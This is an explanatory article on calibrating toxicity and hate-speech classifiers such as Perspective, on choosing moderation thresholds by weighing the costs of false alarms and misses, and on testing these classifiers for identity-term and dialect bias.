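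Perez-Lebel and colleagues emphasise a deeper limitation, which is that calibration concerns averages. Suppose that three-quarters of the texts with a score of 0.8 are plain insults, 95% of them toxic, and the rest contain reclaimed slurs, 35% of them toxic. The average is

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80

so the classifier is perfectly calibrated at this score, but badly wrong about the reclaimed slurs. They call the loss from such hidden differences "grouping loss". A correction that uses only the score can't remove it, because both kinds of text have the same score.

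### How the base rate changes the meaning

A classifier calibrated on one collection of texts can be far off on another simply because toxicity is rarer there. Suppose half the texts in the first collection are toxic, and 8% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones score about 0.8. Four in five texts with that score are then toxic, so 0.8 is correct.

If the same percentages apply to a forum with 10,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic, then 8 toxic comments and 198 harmless ones score about 0.8. Only about 4% of those 206 comments are toxic.

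The general formula uses odds. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, then

new odds = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

For a score of 0.8, the new odds are 4 × (0.01/0.99) / (0.5/0.5) = 4/99, which is a probability of 4/103 = 0.039. The table shows the formula's results for other scores, all calibrated on data in which half the texts are toxic.

| Score | Probability where 10% are toxic | Probability where 1% are toxic |
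|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The formula holds only if toxic texts have the same distribution of scores in both places and harmless texts do too, which often isn't the case. Friends on a gaming forum may swear at each other affectionately, so a larger share of harmless messages will score 0.8 there than on a gardening forum, and the true probability will be lower than the formula gives. The user also needs the new base rate, which usually means labelling a random sample.

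### Platt, temperature and isotonic recalibration

With fresh labels, a user can correct the scores directly, without this assumption. The simplest methods first convert the score p back into a logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T and applies the sigmoid again:

new score = sigmoid(z/T)

Temperature scaling divides the classifier's logit by a constant T, which the user chooses to make a fresh set of labels most likely. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. This corrects overconfidence, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe as common in modern neural networks. It can't correct a change of base rate, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T.

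Platt scaling fits two numbers:

new score = sigmoid(az + b)

The base-rate formula is the special case in which a = 1 and b is the logarithm of the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If the share of toxic text falls from 50% to 1%, b is −4.6.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. If the data break this rule, the method merges neighbouring bins until they no longer do. If 12 of 120 comments in one bin are toxic but only 4 of 80 in the next bin up, it merges the two and gives all 200 comments a probability of 16/200 = 0.08. The resulting curve is a staircase, so many different raw scores map to the same probability. Isotonic regression can fit shapes that the other two methods would miss, but it needs more labelled comments because it estimates many steps instead of one or two numbers.

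None of these methods makes the model better at telling toxic texts from harmless ones. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a preserve the order of the scores, and isotonic regression only adds ties. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that if the calibration curve never falls, moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating for a yes-or-no decision. Recalibration is most useful to someone who needs the probabilities themselves, for example to estimate how many comments are toxic.

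### The dispute over Perspective's scale

Jigsaw has described Perspective's score in several ways. Its research group, Conversation AI, wrote that the early toxicity model scored a text by its similarity to comments people had called toxic. On an archived home page, Jigsaw calls the score the likelihood that "someone" will perceive the text as toxic, and on another version it refers to the text's perceived impact on a conversation. "Someone" is ambiguous. If it meant at least one reader out of ten, a comment that 20% of people found toxic should score 0.89.

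The developer documentation was more specific and gave the share-of-people reading. According to the passage the Detoxify user quoted, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic".

Hartmann and colleagues cite Jigsaw's technical documentation for the claim that Jigsaw normalised its toxicity scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. They conclude that the scores match no real-world quantity, whether prevalence, severity or agreement between annotators. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported that Jigsaw calibrated the scores with isotonic regression. Jigsaw hadn't published the full method, but Vidgen, Staton and colleagues understood its main purpose to be keeping 0.8 useful as a moderation threshold when the model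 changed.

The two accounts are compatible. If Jigsaw fitted an isotonic curve to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, then about 80% of the texts that scored 0.8 in that dataset were toxic. The score is then a real probability, but for a dataset unlike any ordinary forum, so Hartmann and colleagues are right that users couldn't take it at face value.

Even if 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are offensive, that doesn't support the documentation's "8 out of 10 people" wording, because it is a share of texts, not of people. People find "You are an idiot" just as rude when the comments around it are polite, so the documentation could be right about that comment. But if most texts with a score of 0.8 on a forum are harmless, fewer than 80% of people would object to a typical one.

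### What happened when researchers recalibrated Perspective

Vidgen and colleagues collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They sampled 1,000 evenly across Perspective's score range, 50 from each interval of 0.05, and had five trained annotators label each one using Perspective's definition of toxicity. They then fitted a smooth curve to the majority votes. At a score of about 0.7, the probability that most annotators would label a tweet toxic was only about 0.2. Isotonic regression gave a similar curve.

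To test the method, they fitted a curve to 80% of the tweets and applied it to the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and label, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Most of this improvement probably came from lowering the scores overall. If 10% of the test tweets were toxic, giving every tweet a score of 0.1 would have lowered the Brier score to 0.09.

Their result also allows a rough test of the base-rate formula. If Perspective was calibrated on a half-toxic dataset, a score of 0.7 should become 0.2 where about 10% of tweets are toxic. The true base rate was probably well below 10%, because individual annotators marked between 12 and 103 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, and the sample had many more high-scoring tweets than a random one would. At 3%, the formula would turn 0.7 into 0.07. This correction is in the right direction but too large, which is a good reason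 to collect labels where possible.

Uncertainty about the curve fell as Vidgen and colleagues added labels, but the improvement was slowing by 1,000 labels. That number is a useful guide for one classifier and one kind of text, not a general rule. Uncertainty was greatest between about 0.5 and 0.8, where annotators disagreed more, so Vidgen and colleagues suggest concentrating further labelling there.

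Sampling evenly across the range of scores is also important, because if 1% of tweets are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten toxic ones, too few to assess high scores reliably. A researcher who samples evenly must weight each bin by the number of tweets it has in the full dataset when calculating ECE or estimating the total number of toxic tweets.

These results are from 2020, and later evidence shows that Perspective's scale differed between languages and changed over time. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and English machine translations of them. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. The scores of Italian tweets hardly changed when the researchers translated them into English, which suggests that the German scores didn't drop just because translation softened the insults. German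 summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, so a score of 0.8 can't have had the same meaning in both languages.

A few values, each repeated to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Tweets from the other countries showed no such pattern. An isotonic curve fitted to too little German data would have steps that produce repeated scores like these. But Nogara and colleagues couldn't inspect the model, so this explanation is a guess.

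Perspective's score for the same text can change over time. In a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore text that GPT-3 had written in response to toxic prompts. The expected maximum toxicity, which averages the highest score among several responses to each prompt, fell from 0.75 to 0.62, even though toxicity was among the three attributes that changed least. Any steps Jigsaw took to keep the scale stable therefore didn't keep scores comparable between versions.

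### Other classifiers and other annotators

Like Perspective, a hate-speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues was poorly calibrated when Vidgen and colleagues tested it on a second sample of 1,000 tweets. Even at the highest scores, the estimated probability that a tweet was hateful never exceeded 0.4. Recalibration can make such scores match the estimated probabilities, but it can't find any tweets that are very likely to be hateful.

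In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) report that the scores of two newer models, ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard 3, cluster near 0 or 1 and are poorly calibrated. They noticed this when they subtracted each identity group's average error from the models' scores, to correct for scoring some groups too high or too low. With the correction, Perspective's identity-attack model caught 78% of hateful posts about women, up from 62%. ToxDect-roberta caught 26%, up from 25%, because a small adjustment seldom moves a score near 0 past the threshold.

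Extreme scores aren't always wrong, however. The larger Llama Guard model had an F1 of 0.95 on these test posts, and a model that is nearly always right should usually give scores near 0 or 1. But its scores should be less extreme for texts that people disagree about.

Fine-tuned encoders can be well calibrated on texts and labels like those they learned from. In Surana's study of Civil Comments, the average calibration gap was 0.013 before the reweighting increased it. So Hartmann and colleagues go too far in suggesting that classifiers' scores in general don't correspond to anything measurable. But a model that is well calibrated on Civil Comments is calibrated to the judgements of the people who labelled those comments, and other people may judge differently.

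Vidgen and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of their five annotators. All five curves were well below Perspective's scores, so the annotators agreed that the scores were too high. They disagreed about by how much, since one annotator labelled nearly nine times as many tweets toxic as another did. The annotators on the project were all university-educated Europeans aged 18 to 30 with similar training.

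Differences between groups are usually smaller. If a score of 0.8 were correct for the other participants in Kumar and colleagues' study, the odds ratio of 1.64 would make it about 0.87 for LGBTQ+ participants. Recalibrating on labels from the new group can correct this difference if the group is stricter about all texts to a similar degree, but it works less well if the groups object to different texts. If half the texts that score 0.8 offend one group and the other half offend the other, the two groups' calibration curves are the same at that score, and the score can't show which texts offend which group.

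## Choosing a threshold

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a moderator deciding which messages to flag has to weigh how bad it is to flag a harmless message against how bad it is to miss a threat.

### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

Suppose that a message has probability p of being a threat, a false alarm costs a, and a missed threat costs m. If the site flags the message, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)a. If it doesn't flag the message, the expected cost is pm. Flagging is cheaper when

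(1 − p)a < pm, or p > a / (a + m)

If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio between how bad the two mistakes are affects the result, so the units don't matter.

Flagging a message that is 90% likely to be harmless can be reasonable if missing a harmful one would do much more damage than a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is probably legitimate. The bank loses more from fraud on larger payments, so its threshold should fall as the payment gets larger. A site could likewise use a lower threshold for messages that mention someone's home address.

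Elkan's general formula also includes the costs of correct decisions. These matter when a moderator reads every flagged message, because reading takes time whether or not the message is a threat. If a review costs r and always leads to the right decision, and a missed threat costs m, the threshold is r/m. If a missed threat is as bad as 50 reviews, the threshold is 0.02. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A team that counts a caught threat as a gain of 9 and a missed one as a loss of 9 has counted the same harm twice.

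The rule applies to probabilities, which raw scores often are not. A user can recalibrate the scores or look up the raw score that corresponds to the probability the rule gives. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a threshold of 0.2. In the election tweets that Vidgen and colleagues studied, that probability corresponded to a Perspective score of about 0.7.

### When threats are rare

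Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are threats, and a model has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 threats and 999 of the 99,900 other messages. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged messages are threats.

If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, catching 90 threats prevents as much harm as 810 false alarms cause. The model raises 999 false alarms, so the site would do better to flag nothing. At that ratio, flagging a message is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of being a threat, or odds of 1 to 9. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the evidence has to multiply them by more than 111. A flag from this model multiplies them by only 0.90/0.01 = 90.

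A different threshold may still make the model useful. The table adds two invented thresholds to the example and shows the net saving under three assumptions about how bad a missed threat is.

| Threshold | Threats caught | False alarms | Threats among flags | Miss 9 times as bad | Miss 100 times as bad | Miss 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | −4,113 | 4,805 | 93,005 |
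| Middle | 90 | 999 | 8% | −189 | 8,001 | 89,001 |
| High | 60 | 100 | 38% | 440 | 5,900 | 59,900 |

Each of the three thresholds is best for some users. But the percentages of threats among flags are averages over all flags, so they can make a lower threshold look better than it is. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 30 more threats and adds 899 false alarms, so only 3% of the additional flags are threats.

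### Reviewing, deleting and counting

A moderator who ranks messages by score may not need to set a threshold in advance, because they can start at the top and read until they run out of time. Jigsaw's documentation, reproduced in ModsysML's *Google*, also bases the threshold on the available staff. It suggests that a site with few moderators could hold comments that score 0.9 or more and publish the rest, while a large publisher might review everything but spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

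Another approach is to choose the threshold that catches a given share of the offensive text. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017) describes this for a model that detects damaging edits to Wikipedia, a different task with the same trade-off. A threshold of 0.09 caught 90% of damaging edits, but volunteers had to check 23% of all edits, and only 13% of those were damaging. With a threshold of 0.15, they had to check 19% of all edits, but the model caught only 84% of the damaging ones.

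Automatic deletion usually needs a much higher threshold, because nobody corrects a false alarm before the comment disappears. A site can combine the two approaches. If wrongly deleting a message costs d, then publishing has an expected cost of pm, deleting costs (1 − p)d and reviewing costs r. Review is the cheapest choice when

r/m < p < 1 − r/d

If missing a threat is as bad as doing 50 unnecessary reviews, and wrongly deleting a message is as bad as doing 20, moderators should read messages whose probability of being a threat is between 0.02 and 0.95. The site can publish messages below this range and delete those above it without review, as long as the probabilities at the extremes are accurate.

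Products differ in how much moderation they automate. Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes a comment system that warns the writer when a comment scores above 0.8 and holds the revised comment for a moderator if it still scores above the threshold. LiveLike's *AI content Moderation* describes a chat service that hides messages and then lists them for human review, with a default threshold of 0.99. According to a Jigsaw press release, the gaming platform FACEIT used Perspective's scores to issue warnings or bans, and a human moderator handled appeals. Jigsaw's documentation advises against fully automated moderation.

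The New York Times used scores differently from FACEIT, approving the comments most likely to pass a manual review. The main risk of this approach is publishing an abusive comment, so the score below which comments are approved has to be low.

A researcher who counts threats cares about the total. At the middle threshold in the table, the model flags almost eleven times as many messages as there are threats, and even at the high one it flags 160. The count is right only at a threshold where false alarms and misses happen to be equal, so it is usually better to correct it for the model's errors. In its documentation, Jigsaw suggests that social scientists studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9. For filtering training data it recommends 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. These are reasonable starting points, but they don't reflect how common harassment is in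 a particular dataset.

### What default thresholds imply

Many users adopt a threshold that somebody else chose. If the scores were calibrated, using a threshold t would mean treating a false alarm as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Implied cost of a false alarm, relative to a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Default in Gravity Forms' *Moderation Add-On Settings Reference*, for web forms | 1 |
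| 0.7 | Unitary's suggested starting point for Detoxify | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | Coral's default | 4 |
| 0.9 | Unitary's default for threats in its moderation product | 9 |
| 0.99 | LiveLike's default | 99 |

Unitary's *How to select thresholds* warns that the product's scores are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.9 could correspond to a much lower probability. The default threshold of 0.9 for threats therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Unitary considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed threat, the reverse of the earlier example. Unitary chose its defaults to maximise F1 on its own data, and recommends that customers set a separate threshold for each category using labelled examples of their own content.

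A default threshold that works for one model and one collection of texts can be badly wrong for another. Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies that used Perspective didn't report their threshold, so readers of published research often can't check whether it was suitable.

### Fitting a threshold to labelled comments

Labelling a sample is better, but the researcher then has to decide what to maximise. Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues (2023), in *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety*, chose accuracy. They labelled 943 tweets, tried Perspective thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked 0.6, which gave 95% accuracy. Only 64 tweets were toxic, so flagging nothing would have given 93.2%. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 gave 94%, a difference of about nine tweets, which is too small to settle the choice. Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which is why Elkan associates it with a threshold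 of 0.5 on true probabilities.

F1 gives more weight to the rare category, but it has its own hidden cost ratio. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (flagged texts + toxic texts)

Flagging one more text with probability p adds p to the expected number of true positives and 1 to the number of flagged texts. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold on calibrated scores is therefore half the highest F1 the classifier can reach, which is 0.4 for a classifier that reaches 0.8 and 0.15 for one that reaches 0.3. Choosing the threshold this way implies relative costs for misses and false alarms that depend on how good the classifier is, although the harm done by a missed threat doesn't. In the rare-threat table, someone who chose the threshold with the highest F1 would pick the high one (0.46, compared with 0.15 at the middle one), even if they thought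 a missed threat was 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

A third method is to choose the threshold at which the classifier flags the same share of texts as people did, as Yue did when comparing classifiers on Civil Comments. On the labelled sample, this produces equal numbers of misses and false alarms. But matching the human rate doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, because a program that flagged comments at random could match it too. The rate also has to come from a representative sample. Aleksandric and colleagues deliberately included conversations with high toxicity scores in their labelled sample, and 6.8% of its tweets were toxic. At a threshold of 0.6, Perspective flagged 3.9% of the full dataset, or 20,544 tweets. Matching the sample's rate would have meant flagging about 36,000. Matching the same fixed rate in each year would also erase any real change between years.

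All of these methods need enough positive examples. If a sample contains only ten threats and the classifier catches nine of them at a given threshold, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 55% to almost 100%, so the researcher can't tell an excellent threshold from a poor one.

Testing a threshold on the same labels used to choose it makes the result look better than it is. Unitary's guide includes code that tries thresholds in steps of 0.01 and reports the best F1, and demonstrates it on ten items with random scores and labels. If five of the ten labels were positive, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67, so the search would almost always report at least 0.67 even though the scores are random. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and measuring performance on another. The software library scikit-learn has a tool that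 searches for the threshold with the lowest cost, using costs the user supplies, so minimising cost needn't take more programming than maximising F1.

### How sensitive the results are

Some classifiers are much less sensitive to the threshold than others. In their 2026 replication of the HateBench benchmark, Becker and colleagues plotted each detector's F1 across the range of thresholds.

| Detectors | What happens to F1 as the threshold moves |
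|---|---|
| Both Detoxify models, LFTW, TweetHate | Changes little over a wide range |
| Perspective, OpenAI's omni-moderation | Rises to a peak and falls away on both sides |
| HSBERT, BERT-HateXplain | Changes sharply and is best at a low threshold |

A flat curve shows that few texts have scores in the middle, but some of the extreme scores can still be wrong. Becker and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they interpret the flat curves as a sign that those detectors separate hateful from harmless texts well. At its best threshold, the original Detoxify model had a precision of 0.72, and its F1 of 0.80 was slightly below Perspective's 0.82. A flat curve makes a badly chosen threshold less harmful, but it also gives the user less control over the balance between misses and false alarms.

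The original HateBench study didn't report its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues worked them out from the published scores when they replicated it. They found an inconsistency in one experiment, where the original researchers altered hateful texts to see whether detectors would stop recognising them. The researchers had selected the texts using a threshold of 0.055 for OpenAI's older moderation model, but judged the altered versions using a higher one. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as evading detection before they were altered.

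Reporting results at several thresholds would make such problems easier to see. It can also show that the threshold isn't the cause of poor performance. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of political incivility in congressional tweets in which Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

However, a summary over all possible thresholds can be misleading. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes the objection that if two classifiers' performance curves cross, and the real cost ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing point, an average over every ratio is worthless. It is more useful to report results for the range of cost ratios that users might plausibly have. For threats, a miss might be anywhere from nine to 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but a false alarm is unlikely to be worse than a miss.

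### When the classifier changes

A fixed threshold can stop working when the classifier behind it is updated. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with the version of Perspective available in February 2023. They report that the number of prompts labelled toxic (scoring above 0.5) had fallen by 49% since 2020, although their counts, 21,744 and 11,676, give a fall of 46%. The drop was larger at higher thresholds. The dataset originally included about 25,000 full texts with scores of 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 still scored that high. Scores for threats shifted about twice as far as those for toxicity.

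Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the output of 37 language models in the HELM benchmark, which was about six months old. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic) because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. The ranking was fragile even before the update, because a difference of 1.7 percentage points could move a model twelve places.

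Researchers often make the less obvious error of mixing versions. They sort prompts into toxic and harmless by their published scores, which come from an older version, but score the models' responses with the current one. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the current version scores as harmless, and these tend to draw milder responses. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts.

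They recommend recording the date of scoring, publishing the scored texts and rescoring old texts before comparing them with new ones. Benchmark maintainers should keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, they need to rescore the texts behind earlier results as well. A moderator who runs the same check and finds a change should choose a new threshold. After Perspective closes, the advice will still apply to other services that companies update. Becker and colleagues avoided the problem with OpenAI's moderation service by requesting a dated version of the model instead of the latest one.

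### One threshold or several

The same score can also mean different things for different kinds of text. Perspective scored German tweets higher than their English translations, and Nogara and colleagues estimated that a site using one threshold for both would therefore moderate four times as many tweets and users in German. A separate threshold for German would clearly help, and it is practical because software can easily identify the language and a site can label a sample in each language.

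The same argument can apply to comments about different groups. Becker and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its overall F1, and found that nearly all the detectors then wrongly flagged many texts about gay people. The original study's results didn't show this problem, so they suspect their thresholds caused it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that changing a single threshold can't correct scores that are too high for one subgroup and too low for another. Using separate thresholds can correct for this, but only if the site can identify the subgroup and has enough labelled examples from it. Some comments mention several groups, and people might learn to add a group's name to an insult if that made the site more lenient.

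Calibrating the scores for each group would remove that reason for separate thresholds but leave a harder disagreement. Suppose a classifier gives every comment a score of either 0.1 or 0.6, both scores are correct probabilities for each of two groups, and the site flags comments that score 0.6. The table covers 1,000 comments about each group.

| Comments about | Flagged | Toxic among flagged | Harmless comments in total | Share of harmless comments flagged |
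|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 10% |
| Group B | 50 | 30 (60%) | 875 | 2% |

A flag is equally likely to be right for either group, but someone who writes a harmless comment about group A is over four times as likely to have it flagged as someone who writes one about the other group. To equalise those rates, the site would have to treat comments differently even when they are equally likely to be toxic. People who care most about the writers of harmless comments may accept that, but those who want the same evidence to lead to the same decision won't. No choice of threshold can reduce this conflict, but a classifier that was better at recognising harmless comments about group A would.

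## Tests of what the classifier responds to

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are comments from the same dataset kept out of training. A good result is weak evidence that the classifier recognises abuse, because a shortcut that works on the training comments usually works on the held-out ones too. If almost every comment in the dataset that contains a certain slur is abusive, a model that has learned only to spot the slur will do well on both. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) adds that hate-speech datasets differ in their sources, sampling and annotation, so a model can pick up the quirks of one dataset and do badly on another.

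Tests on held-out data can also miss serious errors if they affect few comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines an early Jigsaw model that gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the Wikipedia comments used to build the model, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since 9.6% of all comments were toxic, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

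The test set had 31,866 comments. At these rates, about 67 of the roughly 28,800 harmless ones would contain "gay". Even if the model ranked all 67 above every toxic comment, the AUC would fall by at most 67/28,800, or 0.002.

### Identity words

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled them with dozens of identity terms. Some templates were plainly harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and others toxic ("I hate all ___"). The template determines the label, so if the model makes more mistakes with one term than with another, the term causes the difference.

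As a remedy, they then added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. They trained a control model with the same number of random passages. For each model, they added up the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. Compared with the original model, the total was 29% lower with the targeted passages and 5% higher with the random ones. On ordinary held-out comments, the AUC was 0.960 for the original model and 0.959 with the targeted passages, so a developer who compared only AUCs would have slightly preferred the more biased model.

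Because false-positive rates depend on a threshold, Borkan and colleagues proposed three AUCs that can be calculated without one. In the metrics' names, "background" means every comment that doesn't mention the group.

| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The model can't separate the two within the group |
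| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | About the group | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | About the group | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

Suppose a model gives ten comments these scores:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.65, 0.75 |
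| Background | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 |

Among the comments that mention gay people, both toxic ones score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1, because the scores of those toxic comments, 0.85 and 0.95, are higher than every harmless background score. The BPSN AUC compares each of the 3 toxic background comments with each of the 2 harmless comments about gay people, which gives 6 pairs. The toxic comment with 0.60 scores below both harmless comments, the one with 0.70 scores above one of them, and the one with 0.90 scores above both. The BPSN AUC is therefore 3/6 = 0.5, no better than guessing.

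The overall AUC is 22/25 = 0.88, which does not show where the errors are. A threshold of 0.6 would catch all the toxic comments but also flag both harmless comments about gay people. Raising it to 0.8 would avoid flagging those two but miss two toxic background comments.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, from before and after Jigsaw adopted the remedy. On template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". Among harmless sentences, one with "gay" outscored a background sentence 98% of the time before the remedy and still 97% of the time after it, though by a smaller margin.

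Real comments showed more bias than the templates did. The improvement was mostly limited to comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data. Results didn't improve for comments about Black and Asian people, for whom it had added none. Results on real comments are also harder to interpret. About 28% of comments mentioning gay people were toxic, compared with 8% overall, so when a comment is ambiguous, there is some reason for a calibrated model to score it higher if it mentions gay people. A low BPSN AUC shows that harmless comments about a group get high scores, but not whether the model gives too much weight to the mention of the group.

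Templates test only the words that somebody thought to include. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) used celebrities' names. "I hate Justin Timberlake" got a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" got 0.69, so a threshold of 0.75 would flag only the first.

Newer models still have the problem to varying degrees. Jin and colleagues inserted seven groups into each of 333 templates and measured how far each group's scores were from the template's median. All five models they tested scored sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims too high, and sentences about women and disabled people too low. ToxDect-roberta had the largest bias, although its developers had specifically tried to reduce such biases. Its scores for sentences about Black people averaged 0.34 above the median. The larger of two Llama Guard 3 models, from 2024, was less biased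 than the smaller one. In 2026, Becker and colleagues found that most detectors wrongly flagged many texts about gay people.

### Dialect

Identity templates can't detect bias against the way people write, because the sentences are all in standard English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked at African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. Their example, "I saw his ass yesterday", isn't offensive to speakers of the dialect, but Perspective scored it 0.95, compared with 0.06 for "I saw him yesterday".

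The researchers used a program that estimates dialect from words to label the tweets in two widely used datasets, then trained a classifier on each dataset, using an older kind of neural network than BERT. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly applied a label to tweets in African American English (AAE) and in "White-aligned" English, the researchers' term for wording typical of white users.

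| Training data | Wrong label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifier in the top row was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%), so someone who compared accuracy by dialect would have concluded that it favoured AAE. Both figures can be right only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of the AAE tweets in the test data offensive. A classifier that labels nearly all of them offensive then makes few mistakes overall. The dataset's creators had found tweets by searching for terms from a list of hate speech, which probably explains part of that 88%.

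The labels could themselves be wrong, and a false-positive rate can't reveal that, because it counts a harmless tweet as an error only if annotators recognised it as harmless. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on annotators. Three separate sets of workers rated a sample of 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. One set got no extra information, one learned the tweet's likely dialect, and one was also encouraged to think about the author's likely race. These are the results for AAE tweets:

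| Information given to workers | "Could offend anyone": yes | "Offends you": yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the top row are significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. The experiment shows that labels for the same tweets depend on what annotators know about the writer. It is weaker evidence about which labels are right, because some workers may have avoided calling tweets offensive so as not to seem prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers were white. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels to see whether its bias fell.

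They also ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race. It gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. This gap is narrower than the one between dialects, which is expected if many African Americans tweet in standard English. Calling the gap bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. Sap and colleagues say they assume this and don't test it.

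The bias extends beyond their two main datasets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found it in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Later, to correct the labels, the ToxDect-roberta researchers had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into White-aligned English, and relabelled a toxic tweet if a classifier rated its translation harmless. According to Jin and colleagues, this reduced dialect bias more than other methods did. But the same model had the largest bias against mentions of Black people, so a good result on a dialect test is weak evidence that a model treats identity words fairly.

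### Negation, counterspeech and direct threats

Functional tests measure whether a model can handle a particular kind of sentence, while identity and dialect tests measure unequal treatment. In interviews, Röttger and colleagues asked 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong, then wrote 29 functional tests. Eighteen contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones that look similar, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each sentence, and the final set has 3,728 sentences.

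In December 2020 and January 2021, they tested four models. Two were BERT models, each fine-tuned on one of the Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues had used. The other two were Perspective's identity-attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, and a commercial service called SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage each model got right on some of the tests.

| Test | Right answer | BERT, smaller dataset | BERT, larger dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
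|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 87 | 76 | 100 | 5 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | Harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Swearing at nobody | Harmless | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 44 | 38 | 74 | 23 |

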